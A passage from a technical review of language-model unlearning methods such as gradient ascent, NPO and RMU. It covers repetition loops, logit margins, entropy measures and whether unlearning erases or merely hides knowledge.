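| Original | 0.02 | 8.60 | 4.90 | 0.98 | 4.99 |
| GA + retain loss | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.01 | 0.06 | 1.39 |
| GA + KL penalty | 1.00 | 43.71 | 1.20 | 0.13 | 3.19 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.99 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 3.76 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 0.82 | 27.08 | 4.65 | 0.35 | 4.75 |

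GA with a retain loss had the lowest perplexity on the forget set and the lowest fluency. Its perplexity of 1.33 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.75, compared with 0.12 for the original model. The probability was higher because the model was usually repeating the previous token. When asked how fans could contact the fictitious author Priya Gupta, models unlearned with GA and with NPO both wrote "at" 128 times, the length limit. These answers had perplexities of 1.22 and 1.25.

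Even an unlikely first word hardly affects the average loss per token. Suppose a model gives the first "at" a probability of 0.01 and each of the next 127 a probability of 0.8. The first token adds 4.6 nats to the total loss and the others add 0.22 each, so the perplexity of the whole answer is 1.29. Because repetition is easy to predict, an answer can have low perplexity even when it isn't worth reading.

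High perplexity does not identify good answers. NPO with a KL penalty produced fluent text at a perplexity of 27, while GA with the same penalty produced nonsense at 44. The runs in the table used different learning rates, so they don't isolate the effect of the retain term.

A few extreme values can also dominate perplexity when it is averaged over many answers. On TOFU, a variant of NPO with a retain loss averaged more than 10 million, although one of its printed answers, which consisted entirely of line breaks, had a perplexity of 1.90. Gemma's average after GA with a retain loss was over a million. That would fit the flatter distributions in the top-five analysis, but a few strings of random tokens could have produced the same average even if other answers were repetitive.

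### Blank space, "Harry" and "ikea"

Repeated words appeared in some of the earliest experiments on unlearning in language models. Yao and colleagues trained three models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, then tried to remove the book with GA, using a KL penalty on other books to protect the rest of what the models had learned. To test for leaks, they gave each model a passage of about 200 characters and had it continue the text with the most likely token at each step.

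OPT-1.3B continued all six printed passages with "Harry Harry Harry". Three came from the part of the book used in unlearning and three from the part held back for testing. One describes a giant chessboard and doesn't contain Harry's name. OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 instead produced blank space in the printed examples. All three models had a leak rate of 0% and a diversity score of 0.007, so about one token in 140 was new. Yao and colleagues marked the fluency of such text as "not meaningful" because they had noticed that perplexity is not very informative for repeated characters.

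Their diversity score can also be misleading. When they used GA to unlearn harmful replies, Llama 2 often answered with fragments of the word "text" run together without spaces. The unlearned model scored 0.953 for diversity, far above the original model's 0.355, probably because the metric counted each unbroken string as one unique word.

The same set of examples includes a run of "ikea ikea ikea" from a baseline without GA, in which Yao and colleagues only continued training OPT-1.3B on other books. That model wrote "ikea" nine times in reply to the chessboard passage, then went back to writing about chessmen. A small model can therefore fall into a loop without being trained against a forget answer. The repetition of "Harry" after GA, by contrast, continued to the end of the printed text.

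The GA models with the KL penalty still wrote normal prose on ordinary book passages. When Yao and colleagues ran GA on harmful replies without the penalty, answers to harmless questions broke down too. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, the model repeated the label "### Answer:". Together with the results for "always", this suggests that a retain term can confine the repetition to prompts that resemble the forget set.

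It is harder to say how close the resemblance must be. In *ReLearn*, a GA model with a retain loss failed on most questions about facts it was supposed to keep, and one of the failed answers began "Besides the at at the Venice". Yet its MMLU score fell only from 45.2% to 44.2%, and its score on a set of written maths problems from 19.0% to 18.6%. Questions about private and public facts of the same fictitious authors are probably much more similar to each other than to maths problems.

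### How one word can win at many positions

The rise of a leading competitor does not fully explain these outputs. Historical fiction, a mailing address and the next line of a novel have different plausible alternatives. If probability simply moved to the runner-up at each position, the model would give a wrong genre, a wrong address and a wrong line, not the same word every time. A chain of four steps can explain the repetition, although researchers have measured only parts of it.

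The target first loses probability to answers that the model already found likely. Li and colleagues measured this in their high band, and the change in the most likely token in the NPO model from *ReLearn* suggests the same.

The updates from different forget tokens add up because hidden states share a large component. A word that fits many contexts gains a little from each, and its net gain depends on how often the model predicts it compared with how often it is the target.

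Suppose "at" is the target at 5% of the forget positions, and the model gives it an average probability of 10% over all positions. Its net push is proportional to 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. If its average probability rises to 50%, the push becomes 0.45, nine times as strong. Another word that is the target equally often but has an average probability of 4% gets a push of −0.01 and falls. A small initial difference between two words can therefore determine which of them takes over.

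This would explain how a word can end up repeated even though the forget loss also lowers its probability. "Harry" is a frequent target in a Harry Potter book, and the original answer about Priya Gupta uses "at" twice, before her email address and before her home address. GA lowers the word's probability at those positions, but the increases at all the other positions can outweigh this.

That the forget tokens' contributions to the winner's logit add up is inferred from the formulas. None of these experiments measured how much each token contributed. The word "always" appears in answers about both forgotten authors and the Acropolis, which is good evidence of a change shared across prompts, but it doesn't show whether that change was in the output head or the hidden states.

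There is some evidence that the hidden states changed in Llama-2-7B-chat. *ReLearn* decoded the hidden state at each layer into tokens while the model completed a sentence about Carlos Rivera's mailing address. In the NPO model, the layers before the 20th of 32 still decoded to "address", and the later ones to "at". The output head comes after all these layers, so a change in its "at" row can't be the whole cause. These runs also used LoRA, which usually leaves the head frozen.

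The two models that repeated "always" were Llama 3.2 1B, which uses one matrix for both its input embeddings and output head, and Llama 3.1 8B, which uses separate matrices. Sharing a matrix could strengthen a loop by changing how the model processes its own repeated word, but the 8B model's output shows that a loop can occur without it.

Once a word is the most probable choice at many positions, its lead should grow. This is still an inference for full unlearning runs. The squeezing proof covers only a single step on the logits, and the low perplexities were measured on finished models, so they don't show how the word's probability changed during unlearning.

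The last step happens only when the model generates text. During unlearning, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the original answer, whatever it would have written itself. When it generates text, its own earlier tokens become part of the context, including any "at" it has just written. This would favour another "at", because language models tend to copy patterns from their context and because several identical tokens in a row give the model nearly the same input at each new position.

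A small boost from each repetition can be enough to produce a loop. If the first "at" has a probability of 0.05 and each repetition raises its logit by 1 relative to all other tokens, its probability rises to 0.13, 0.28, 0.51, 0.74 and 0.89 over the next five tokens. With greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, a narrow lead is enough to start the loop. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the repeated "always" doesn't by itself show that the model was confident. The "at" outputs are stronger evidence of confidence because *ReLearn* sampled answers with some randomness, and the model still produced no other word.

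Feedback could also explain why the GA model's top five tokens look random even though its answers have low perplexity. Its probabilities may be spread over many tokens at the start of an answer and become concentrated only after a few repetitions. Printed answers to retain prompts show something similar. One about the parents of a TOFU author starts normally and mentions a pastor father, then alternates endlessly between a dollar sign and a question mark. The answer that begins "Besides the at at the Venice" leaves its loop and returns to it several times, so repeating a word doesn't always keep the model in a loop.

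None of these studies tested the feedback directly. A direct test could insert a few copies of the repeated word into an otherwise normal answer and measure how much they raise the probability of another copy, before and after unlearning. The "ikea" example suggests that some of the loop is ordinary language-model behavior, and the original model's result would show how much.

Fine-tuning data usually marks the end of each answer with a special token. If the forget loss also covers this token, GA makes the model less likely to stop, which would help explain why so many loops run to the length limit.

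A long loop can hide an answer that the model still has. *ReLearn* gave a GA model the beginning of a sentence, "Sven Eriksson resides at", and the model added 128 copies of "at". When the same weights were rounded to a less precise number format, the model wrote "at 77 Frost Street, Stockholm", the address it was supposed to forget. The unneeded "at" still came first, but "77" now had a higher probability than another "at" at the next position. Across the whole test, rounding lowered the forgetting rate by 9.7% for GA and 18.2% for NPO.

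## What the logits of unlearned models show

Generated text reveals one token per position, but the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Gu and colleagues examined these probabilities in models that developers had trained to forget hazardous biology. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from WMDP's biology test and calculated the entropy of the first answer token, which decides the option the model picks:

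$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

The main experiments started from Zephyr-7B-beta. The GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO versions were existing models from Hugging Face, so their developers had chosen the training length and retain weight. A version trained with RMU also came from Hugging Face. RMU, which was introduced alongside WMDP, pushes hidden states in a middle layer towards a random vector instead of lowering the probability of particular tokens.

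GA-type and NPO models had far lower first-token entropy than the original model. Their ten highest logits included a few very large values, often for tokens that Gu and colleagues call "rare or semantically irrelevant", while the original model and RMU had smaller top logits. The entropies are stronger evidence than the logits, since only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) found that RMU's highest logit tended to be lower than the original model's over 30 generated tokens. This agrees with the top-ten logits but, for the same reason, doesn't prove by itself that RMU is less confident.

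### A preference for "E"

Gu and colleagues then added a fifth option, E, which read "I don't know". GA-type models chose E much more often than the other models did, but they chose it about as often when it read "I like the weather in California", so the high rate does not appear to reflect an admission of ignorance.

A further test shuffled the five options so that the added one could appear under any letter. The table shows how often each model chose the added option.

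| | "I don't know" | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87% | 3.69% |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% |
| GradDiff | 19.71% | 17.88% |
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% |
| SimNPO | 20.77% | 19.87% |

A model that guesses at random would score 20%, but so would one that always answers "E", because the added option appears there a fifth of the time. In the earlier test, where the option was fixed at E, random guessing would also have produced 20%, so the GA-type models must have been following the letter or the position. RMU chose "I don't know" only 8.79% of the time in that test, so it had no such preference.

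Results on a second model suggest that the letter itself mattered. This model is Qwen3-8B according to the paper's text but Llama-3-8B according to the caption of its results. A version of NPO trained with SAM, an optimizer that makes unlearning harder to undo, chose E 57.14% of the time with either wording, with a standard deviation of 49.49 points across prompt formats. A model would produce exactly these figures if it always chose E in four of the seven listed formats and never in the other three. Four formats label the options with capital letters, while three use lower-case letters or words such as "alpha" and "mu". If those are the same four formats, unlearning had raised the token "E", and neither the option's content nor its place at the end of the list played a part. NPO without SAM also chose E often, about 71% of the time, but GradDiff chose it less than 1% of the time.

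The damage extended well beyond biology. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the original Zephyr model answered 1,591 correctly, RMU 1,597 and SimNPO 1,332. NPO, GradDiff and the SAM versions of GA and NPO each answered 53 correctly, and all four failed every item in a separate instruction-following test. The shared score of 53 is probably the floor of the general-knowledge test, the number of answers marked correct even when a model produces useless text. The damage looked smaller on MMLU, whose usual scoring compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a model can do fairly well even if most of its probability is on some other token.

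### How far the target falls below its competitors

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* tested 14 unlearning methods on Llama 3 models of three sizes, using TOFU with 10% of the authors to be forgotten. It measured the margin between the target token and its leading competitor, $m = \log p_y - \log p_{\max}$. Most tokens in an answer are easy to predict even for a retrained model, so the study measured the margin only at the position where each model's entropy was highest.

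The table gives the average margins for four of these methods. One is the logit-flattening method from *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025), which trains a model towards equal logits on the forget set. The last three columns give the leading competitor's share of all the probability outside the target. The study also reports the target's average log-odds, and the share follows from

$$\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y} - m = \log\frac{p_{\max}}{1-p_y}.$$

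| | Margin, 1B | Margin, 3B | Margin, 8B | Share, 1B | Share, 3B | Share, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | −2.33 | −1.55 | −5.42 | 24% | 28% | 41% |
| NPO | −2.03 | −1.64 | −2.36 | 10% | 11% | 29% |
| SimNPO | −0.59 | −0.33 | +0.50 | 22% | 36% | 73% |
| Logit flattening | −1.12 | −0.56 | −0.10 | 2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Retrained | −4.01 | −4.17 | −4.93 | 18% | 21% | 29% |

(The shares are geometric means. The study itself puts them between 2% and 11% for the 1B models, but the averages it prints imply a range of 2% to 24%.)

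In the retrained 1B model, the leading competitor is typically about 55 times as likely as the target, compared with only about 8 times after NPO. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the target was more likely relative to its leading competitor than in the retrained model. By this measure, most methods stop too early. The exception, GradDiff on the 8B model, had lost most of its general usefulness. Each model's highest-entropy position may fall on a different word, so these comparisons don't always concern the same token.

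The study attributes the gap to the retain loss. Forget and retain answers share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of a forget token also makes retain answers less likely. The retain loss opposes this, and NPO's forget gradient fades before it can overcome that opposition. The theorem assumes that the retain loss keeps the target's log-odds above some floor, and concludes that the margin must stay above the floor too. This conclusion rests mostly on the assumption, which the study doesn't derive for GradDiff, whose forget gradient doesn't fade. Whatever the cause, the measured log-odds are high enough to guarantee the gap in 34 of the 42 cases.

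Plain GA has no retain loss to keep the margin from falling. At the checkpoint used for comparison, GA's margin was 70.6 below the retrained model's, and the leading competitor was about $10^{32}$ times as likely as the target. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that the weights and gradients of a simpler network, a multilayer perceptron, can also grow without bound under GA. It finds excessive weight growth with GradDiff too, so a retain loss doesn't always prevent this growth.

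### Peaked or flat

Gu and colleagues found very peaked distributions after unlearning, while the margin study's 1B and 3B NPO models spread the remaining probability more evenly than a retrained model does. *ReLearn* reports both patterns, in different models. The table lists the differences.

| Source | Model and method | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, GA-type and NPO | First token of a quiz answer | More peaked than the original |
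| *Crossing the Margin Cliff* | Llama 3 1B and 3B, NPO | Least certain token of a forget answer | Competitors flatter than in a retrained model |
| *ReLearn* | Llama-2-7B-chat, GA and NPO with a retain loss | Text the model generated | Highly predictable repetition |
| *ReLearn* | Gemma-2-2b-it, GA and NPO with a retain loss | Five most likely next tokens | Flatter than the original |

Much of the conflict probably arises because the studies measure different token positions. The margin study measures the flattest distribution in each answer, so it would miss a model that is overconfident at every other position. Gu and colleagues measure a token for which only five letters make sense, on prompts unlike the biology texts used for unlearning. The generated text in *ReLearn* is predictable largely because it repeats itself.

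The amount of damage matters as well. Gu and colleagues measured models that could no longer follow instructions. Among the three GradDiff models in the margin study, the collapsed 8B model also gives the leading competitor the largest share, 41% against 29% for its retrained counterpart. This fits the logit arithmetic, in which pushing the target down for longer favours the leading competitor. But the three models also differ in size. SimNPO's 8B model has an even higher share because it barely unlearned, and the target is still its most likely token.

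A retain loss doesn't explain the disagreement, since GradDiff includes one and appears on both sides. The models in *ReLearn*'s top-five analysis also used SURE, which updates only the parameters most relevant to forgetting at each step, so they may not behave like ordinary GA and NPO models. Separating these causes would require tracking entropy at fixed positions throughout a run, with and without a retain loss, and nobody has yet done this.

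A flat distribution is not always better. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compared several measures of the whole distribution and found that entropy most consistently separates memorized knowledge from fictitious knowledge that a model never learned. A model that doesn't know Montenegro's genre should be uncertain after "in the genre of", but nearly certain that "of" follows "genre". Average entropy over the whole answer could therefore look normal even when a model is overconfident about the genre and confused about grammar.

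### Frequent or rare winners

The other disagreement is about which tokens gain the most probability. Gu and colleagues describe them as rare or irrelevant, while Ren expects high-frequency tokens, and the best-known repetitive outputs repeat "always" and "at". *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) adds support for Ren's view. Its method trains a model towards a chosen distribution, and when that distribution was recalculated from the model during training, the output tended to collapse to "the most frequently occurring token". The loss differs from GA but creates similar feedback, because the token that is currently most probable helps determine the next update.

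At the output head, a token's gain depends on how often the model predicts it at the forget positions compared with how often it is the target there. This is not quite the same as how frequent the token is in general text or in a particular source, and those two frequencies can also differ. The letter "E" is rare as a word in English prose but is one of five expected answers on Gu and colleagues' quiz, and "Harry" is uncommon in general text but very common in a Harry Potter book.

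This could reconcile the two findings. WMDP's forget set consists of biomedical documents, in which common English words are frequent targets, and GA lowers their probability each time. A token that never appears in the documents isn't pushed down this way, but it starts with so little probability that it needs changes in the hidden states, or a long run, to become one of the likeliest tokens. In a shorter run on question-answer pairs, a common word such as "at" starts with more probability and may reach the top first. No study has tested this explanation, and the evidence that rare tokens win is weak. Gu and colleagues base their description on the top logits at one kind of position and don't count how often the winning tokens occur in ordinary text.

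### Listing the tokens that gained

Anyone with access to the models could settle much of this by recording the full distribution before and after unlearning. *CALIBURN* makes a similar comparison for an answer about Harry Potter and finds that NPO spreads its reductions across all the answer's tokens. But it tracks only those tokens, so it can't identify which other tokens gained probability.

1. Give the original and unlearned models each forget question along with the original answer, and record every token's probability at each position of the answer.
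2. Subtract the original probabilities from the unlearned ones, and list the tokens with the largest increases. The increases at a position add up to the total probability moved. Ratios would exaggerate the gains of tokens that remain very improbable.
3. Group the gainers by how often they occur in a large general corpus and how close they are in meaning to the target. It would also help to count how often each one is a target in the forget set. People or a separate language model should judge the meaning, because similarity between the model's own unembedding vectors partly determines which tokens gain.
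4. Repeat the subtraction with a retrained model in place of the unlearned one.

Because training is random, one retrained model may not be enough as a reference, so *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses the whole distribution of possible retrained models. Retraining three or four times with different random seeds would show how much the tokens that gain probability vary by chance.

The table applies the procedure to Montenegro's answer after "in the genre of". All the numbers are invented.

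| Token | Group | Original | Unlearned | Change | Retrained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Historical" | target | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.85 | 0.12 | −0.78 |
| "Period" | close in meaning | 0.03 | 0.40 | +0.37 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| "Romance" | other genre | 0.03 | 0.15 | +0.12 | 0.30 | +0.27 |
| "Mystery" | other genre | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.03 | 0.28 | +0.26 |
| "the" | very frequent word | 0.01 | 0.30 | +0.29 | 0.02 | +0.01 |
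| All others | mixed | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.04 | 0.25 | +0.24 |

Unlearning moved 0.85 of the probability to other tokens. About 44% of that went to "Period", which reveals the answer, and 34% went to "the", which makes the sentence ungrammatical. Only 18% went to the two other genres. In the retrained model, those genres received 68% of the moved probability, and almost none went to "Period" or "the".

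The total variation distance between the unlearned and retrained models' distributions, which is half the sum of their absolute differences, is at least 0.65 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Their entropies are nearly the same, at 1.46 and 1.50 nats if we count the last row as one token. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, regardless of which tokens hold it, so an unlearned model can match a retrained one on entropy even when the wrong tokens gained probability.

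Applying the same steps to saved checkpoints would show whether "Period" ranks first early and "the" ranks first later. Catching loops would also require applying them to the unlearned model's own output, because the original answer never contains ten copies of the same word.

### Scores that look at one token

The standard scores would leave out nearly everything in the toy table. The probability score depends only on the row for "Historical", where the unlearned model appears to forget better than the retrained one. ROUGE-L depends only on the generated text. With greedy decoding, the unlearned model would generate "Period Fiction" and the retrained model "Romance Fiction". If both left the rest of the sentence unchanged, each would match nine of the original ten words and get the same ROUGE-L score.

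Sampling many answers reveals more than taking the most likely one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) found that unlearned models that looked robust under greedy decoding were not robust under sampling, and *Leak@k* (2025) also concludes that unlearning fails under probabilistic decoding. But sampled answers also need to be compared with a retrained model's. In the toy example, the unlearned model has a 64% chance of answering "Historical" at least once in 20 samples. The chance is 92% for the retrained model, which never saw the answer and is only guessing. A retrained model would almost never guess an email address correctly, so even one correct sample would be strong evidence of a leak.

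The usual scores were misleading in the margin study. It averaged four measures of forgetting, including probability and ROUGE-L, with lower values meaning more forgetting. The logit-flattening method had the best average of the 14 methods on the 1B model, at 0.024, compared with 0.296 for NPO. But after each model was fine-tuned on 20 of the forget examples, ROUGE-L on the others rose to 0.428 for logit flattening and 0.348 for NPO. The margins had favored NPO even before this fine-tuning, because the target was closer to the leading competitor after logit flattening than after NPO. Across the 14 methods, models with higher margins generally recovered more of the forgotten text, with a correlation of 0.69 at 1B, 0.65 at 3B and 0.45 at 8B.

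## Is moving probability the cheapest way to satisfy the loss?

Training may raise the probability of other tokens because doing so is easier than forgetting. Gu and colleagues come close to this explanation when they argue that a model can boost unrelated tokens and so reach a large forget loss "without meaningful unlearning". A stronger claim is that boosting other tokens is the easiest way to satisfy the loss, so training will tend to produce this result.

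Taken literally, the claim is almost trivial, because any model that gives the target less probability, including a retrained one, gives other tokens more. The claim becomes testable if it compares two changes to the weights. The first weakens whatever leads the model from the prompt to the target. The second leaves that in place and raises competing tokens until they outrank the target.

No amount of training can satisfy the GA loss, because it has no minimum and, as *Crossing the Margin Cliff* notes, no stationary point. A fair comparison of ways to lower the loss should therefore measure what each requires to reach the same result, such as a competitor that leads the target by $k$ nats at every forget position.

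"Cheapest" could mean the smallest weight change, the fewest training steps or the least damage on the retain set, and an update that minimizes one may not minimize the others. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) considers both weight change and retain damage. It looks for the update that harms the retain set least while improving forgetting by an amount $Q$ and keeping the weight change within a radius $R$. For small updates, the shortest one that achieves $Q$ has length $Q/\lVert g_f\rVert$ and lies along the forget gradient $g_f$. If that direction harms the retain set, a longer update can do less damage.

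### One position

Suppose again that GA changes the logits at one position directly. To first order, a step reduces the loss by $\eta$ times the sum of the squared derivatives:

$$\eta\,\big[(1-p_y)^2 + S\big], \qquad S = \sum_{v\neq y} p_v^2.$$

The first term comes from lowering the target's logit and the second from raising the competitors'. The competitors' share of the gain is therefore

$$\frac{S}{(1-p_y)^2 + S}.$$

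For the likely-target distribution used earlier (0.60 for the target, then 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01), $S$ is 0.074 and $(1-p_y)^2$ is 0.16, so the share is 32%. The share depends only on how the competitors divide the remaining probability, not on its total.

| Competitors | Share of the gain from raising them |
|---|---|
| 49,999 equally likely tokens | 0.002% |
| Four equally likely tokens | 20% |
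| 0.25, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01 | 32% |
| The same four after five GA steps | 47% |
| One token with all the remaining probability | 50% |

The share can't exceed one half, because $S$ is never larger than $(1-p_y)^2$. In the 32% case, raising the competitors alone would take a squared logit change 2.2 times as large as lowering the target alone would for the same gain. At a single position, raising competitors never takes a smaller change than lowering the target, and the smallest change combines them. Zhai and colleagues' assumption that GA mainly lowers the target's logit accounts for the larger part of the gain, but it omits a substantial part, about a third in this case.

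(This split takes the original logits as the starting point. Adding a constant to every logit would shift credit from one part to the other without changing any probability.)

### A thousand targets

The comparison changes when many positions share weights. Suppose the forget set has $N$ positions, each with a different target, and only the output head can change. Each hidden state has length one, and a fraction $c$ of its squared length lies along a single shared direction.

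One option is to raise a single competitor's row along the common direction. If that competitor starts $g$ nats behind the target everywhere, its logit has to rise by $g+k$. The other option is to lower each target's row until the target is $k$ nats below its own runner-up. If the runner-up starts about level with the target, the squared weight changes are

$$C_{\text{raise}} = \frac{(g+k)^2}{c}, \qquad C_{\text{lower}} \approx N k^2.$$

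With $g = 10$, $k = 5$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $c$ close to one, raising the competitor takes a squared change of 225, while lowering the targets takes 25,000. Raising the competitor takes the smaller change whenever there are more than nine targets, since $(g+k)^2/k^2 = 9$. This case is the most favorable to the claim, and it would also explain why one word can take over at unrelated positions.

The result holds under some changes to the assumptions. The hidden states can't be identical, or the model couldn't predict different targets from them, but with $c = 0.1$ the figure for raising is still only 2,250. If the runner-up starts 3 nats behind, as "Romance" is behind "Historical", the figure for lowering the targets is 64,000.

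Other assumptions matter more. $N$ counts distinct target tokens, not positions, because changing the unembedding row for "the" can lower its logit at every position where it is the target. Lowering the targets therefore takes a smaller weight change when the forget set repeats a small vocabulary. In a real model, the hidden states can also change. For example, if the targets are all surnames and their unembedding vectors share a direction, shifting the hidden states away from that direction would lower all their logits together.

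The choice of squared distance matters most. Early in a run, AdamW moves almost every weight by a similar amount per step, so the number of steps depends on the weight that has to move furthest. With $c$ close to one, raising the competitor requires a logit change of 15, while lowering requires changes of only 5 across 1,000 rows, which can all move at the same time. Raising would then take about three times as many steps, even though its squared distance is less than a hundredth as large.

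A short distance also doesn't show what kind of forgetting took place. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this objection to using total weight change to predict whether an unlearned model will resist relearning. The total measures the size of the update but doesn't show whether the update changed weights that matter for the forget set or the retain set.

### Reaching the cheap solution

Even if boosting a single token required the smallest change to the weights, GA might not reach that solution, because it pushes up each competing token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. If the target has a probability of 0.60, a token 10 nats behind has a probability of about 0.00003, and GA pushes its logit up about 15,000 times more weakly than it pushes the target's down.

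Sharing a competitor across positions offsets some of this disadvantage. When the loss averages over 1,000 positions with different targets, each target's row gets its downward push from one position, while the competitor's row gets a small upward push from all 1,000. With a large common direction, this reduces the disadvantage from about 15,000 to about 15. A competitor within about 7 nats of the targets would rise faster than the targets fall.

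But tokens this likely at many positions are usually common words, which are often targets too. The upward and downward pushes on them nearly cancel at first, so the shared boost starts slowly.

AdamW weakens the objection because it can raise unlikely tokens almost as fast as likely ones. But if it raises them all equally, no single token becomes dominant.

The measurements fit a slow start. In the runs by Li and colleagues, the first answers to gain probability were already likely under the original model. Sometimes the nearest alternative hardly differs from the target. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked unlearned Llama-3.1-8B models for the name of a fictitious geology author, Hina Ameen. The NPO model answered "HinaAmeen", without the space, while the model never trained on data about her answered "Anaya Jehangir".

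*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) tests models along a path through weight space from an original model to its unlearned version. For much of the path, the models behave almost like the original. Word-for-word reproduction of the forget text then falls, and knowledge of its content falls later. This suggests that changing the wording takes a smaller weight change than removing the knowledge. However, a score based on exact wording can drop when a single token changes, so the choice of scores may explain some of the delay between the two drops.

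### What a retain loss makes expensive

A boost along the common direction affects every prompt, so in the example above, the boosted token's logit also rises by 15 on retain prompts. If it was 10 nats behind the right answer there, it now leads by 5, and the retain loss rises by about 5 nats per token. Plain GA has no term that penalizes this damage. Adding a retain loss turns the boost from an easy way to satisfy the objective into one of the most heavily penalized.

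An update can avoid this by boosting the token only on forget prompts, which it can do by raising the token's row along a direction that the forget prompts share and the retain prompts lack. If that direction accounts for 5% of the hidden states' squared length, the squared weight change is $225/0.05 = 4{,}500$. This is 20 times the change for the global boost but less than a fifth of the change for lowering 1,000 targets. The model would then behave normally except on prompts that resemble the forget set.

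In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) give a general rule for forgetting the most for a given change on the retain set, which is to divide the forget gradient along each direction by the variance of the retain data along that direction. They ranked directions in the inputs to a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B by their variance on hazardous biology texts. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36% of the variance on harmless biology texts. The top directions decoded to broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and to common words such as "the" and "in".

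By this rule, an update should largely avoid those directions, but four existing methods placed 33% to 41% of the analyzed part of their updates in the top 50. RepSelect, which suppresses those directions before each update, placed about 6% there. A retain loss therefore doesn't automatically lead training to the update that harms the retain set least.

A retain loss also protects only material similar to the retain set. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the update that makes Llama-3.2-1B forget that Paris is the capital of France. They estimated, from the similarity of the two facts' updates, that it unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. For more distant facts, such as what salt contains, the figure was around 10%. A retain set of unrelated text would fail to prevent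 most of this damage.

If forgetting depends on one change shared by many forget prompts, undoing that change for some prompts should also reverse the forgetting on the others. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that unlearning creates a shared "inhibitor" of this kind, which acts only in certain contexts. The paper illustrates this with a small classifier that unlearned two groups of points, A and B. Retraining on B alone raised accuracy on A from 0.02 to 0.93.

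They then unlearned A while protecting B, and afterwards unlearned both, to force the classifier to use separate inhibitors. Retraining on B then raised accuracy on A to only 0.30. The same procedure made Zephyr-7B harder to retrain after RMU and, to a lesser extent, after SimNPO. The results support a shared change but don't show what it does. An inhibitor could raise one competitor or lower many targets.

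### Is hiding cheaper for the retain set?

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how much each neuron in Llama 3.2 3B raised or lowered the probability of a forget answer. If unlearning had erased the knowledge, the neurons that supported the answer should have lost influence. But under GA, NPO and other common methods, the larger change was that neurons opposing the answer gained influence.

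The researchers then added a penalty to GradDiff that discourages this growth. All the models in the table scored 0% on the forget questions after unlearning. The last column gives their accuracy after retraining on a tenth of the forget questions, measured on the other nine-tenths.

| | Accuracy on retain questions | Accuracy recovered by retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 58% | 68% |
| NPO | 78% | 18% |
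| GradDiff | 81% | 48% |
| GradDiff with the penalty | 85% | 15% |

Restricting opposing neurons raised the retain score, from 62% to 76% in Qwen2.5 3B. The score should have fallen if these neurons were the least damaging way to protect the retain set. GradDiff's solution was evidently neither the least damaging nor the most lasting. A neuron can oppose an answer by lowering its logit or by raising another token's, and the measure doesn't distinguish the two, which limits its support for the claim about competitors.

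Sondej and Yang's results support the same conclusion. They followed 50 unlearning runs, each ending with the same retraining attack. The forgetting achieved before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% survived the attack, while most of the later forgetting did not. They chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error. Even so, the forgetting that lasted was the part that raised the retain loss least. We would expect the opposite if real removal raised the retain loss more than moving probability does.

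### Forming an answer and reading it out

Kim and colleagues' main experiment bears on where a model would have to change to forget. They fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B model on all of TOFU and another on everything except 5% of the authors. The second is the retrained model, which they call the oracle.

For each token of a forget answer, they ran the oracle on the question and the answer so far. At one layer, they replaced the oracle's hidden state at the last position with the fully trained model's hidden state from the same layer, then let the oracle's remaining layers finish the computation. The oracle predicted 100% of the forget tokens correctly with this replacement, up from 61% without it, a baseline it could reach because many tokens follow from the question or from grammar.

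The oracle's later layers had never trained on these authors, so the missing facts must already have been in the grafted vector. Kim and colleagues conclude that the earlier layers form the answer and the later ones read it out, using general skills that an ideal unlearned model would also have. Their test is stronger than ordinary activation patching, where the receiving model may already contain the fact.

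How early the graft starts to work is more informative than whether it works at the last layer, where success is expected because only the final normalization and the output head remain. For each token that the oracle missed on its own, the researchers found the earliest layer from which the graft succeeded at every later layer. This boundary varied widely between tokens, so no single layer separates forming from reading out.

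Real forgetting should therefore act before the boundary, whereas raising a competitor's row in the output head acts after it. The model would still form "Historical" but not output it, and anyone who could reverse the change to the head could recover the answer. The graft experiment helps explain why the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes GA as leaving the underlying representations largely intact, although the experiment did not test an unlearned model.

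Kim and colleagues also applied existing losses at the boundary instead of at the output. They estimated the boundary's position by applying the output head to each layer's hidden state and finding the layer from which the target stayed in first place. They measured usefulness as the average ROUGE-L recall on the retain questions and two sets of general questions.

| | Forget quality, at the output | At the boundary | Usefulness, at the output | At the boundary |
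|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| NPO | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| SimNPO | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

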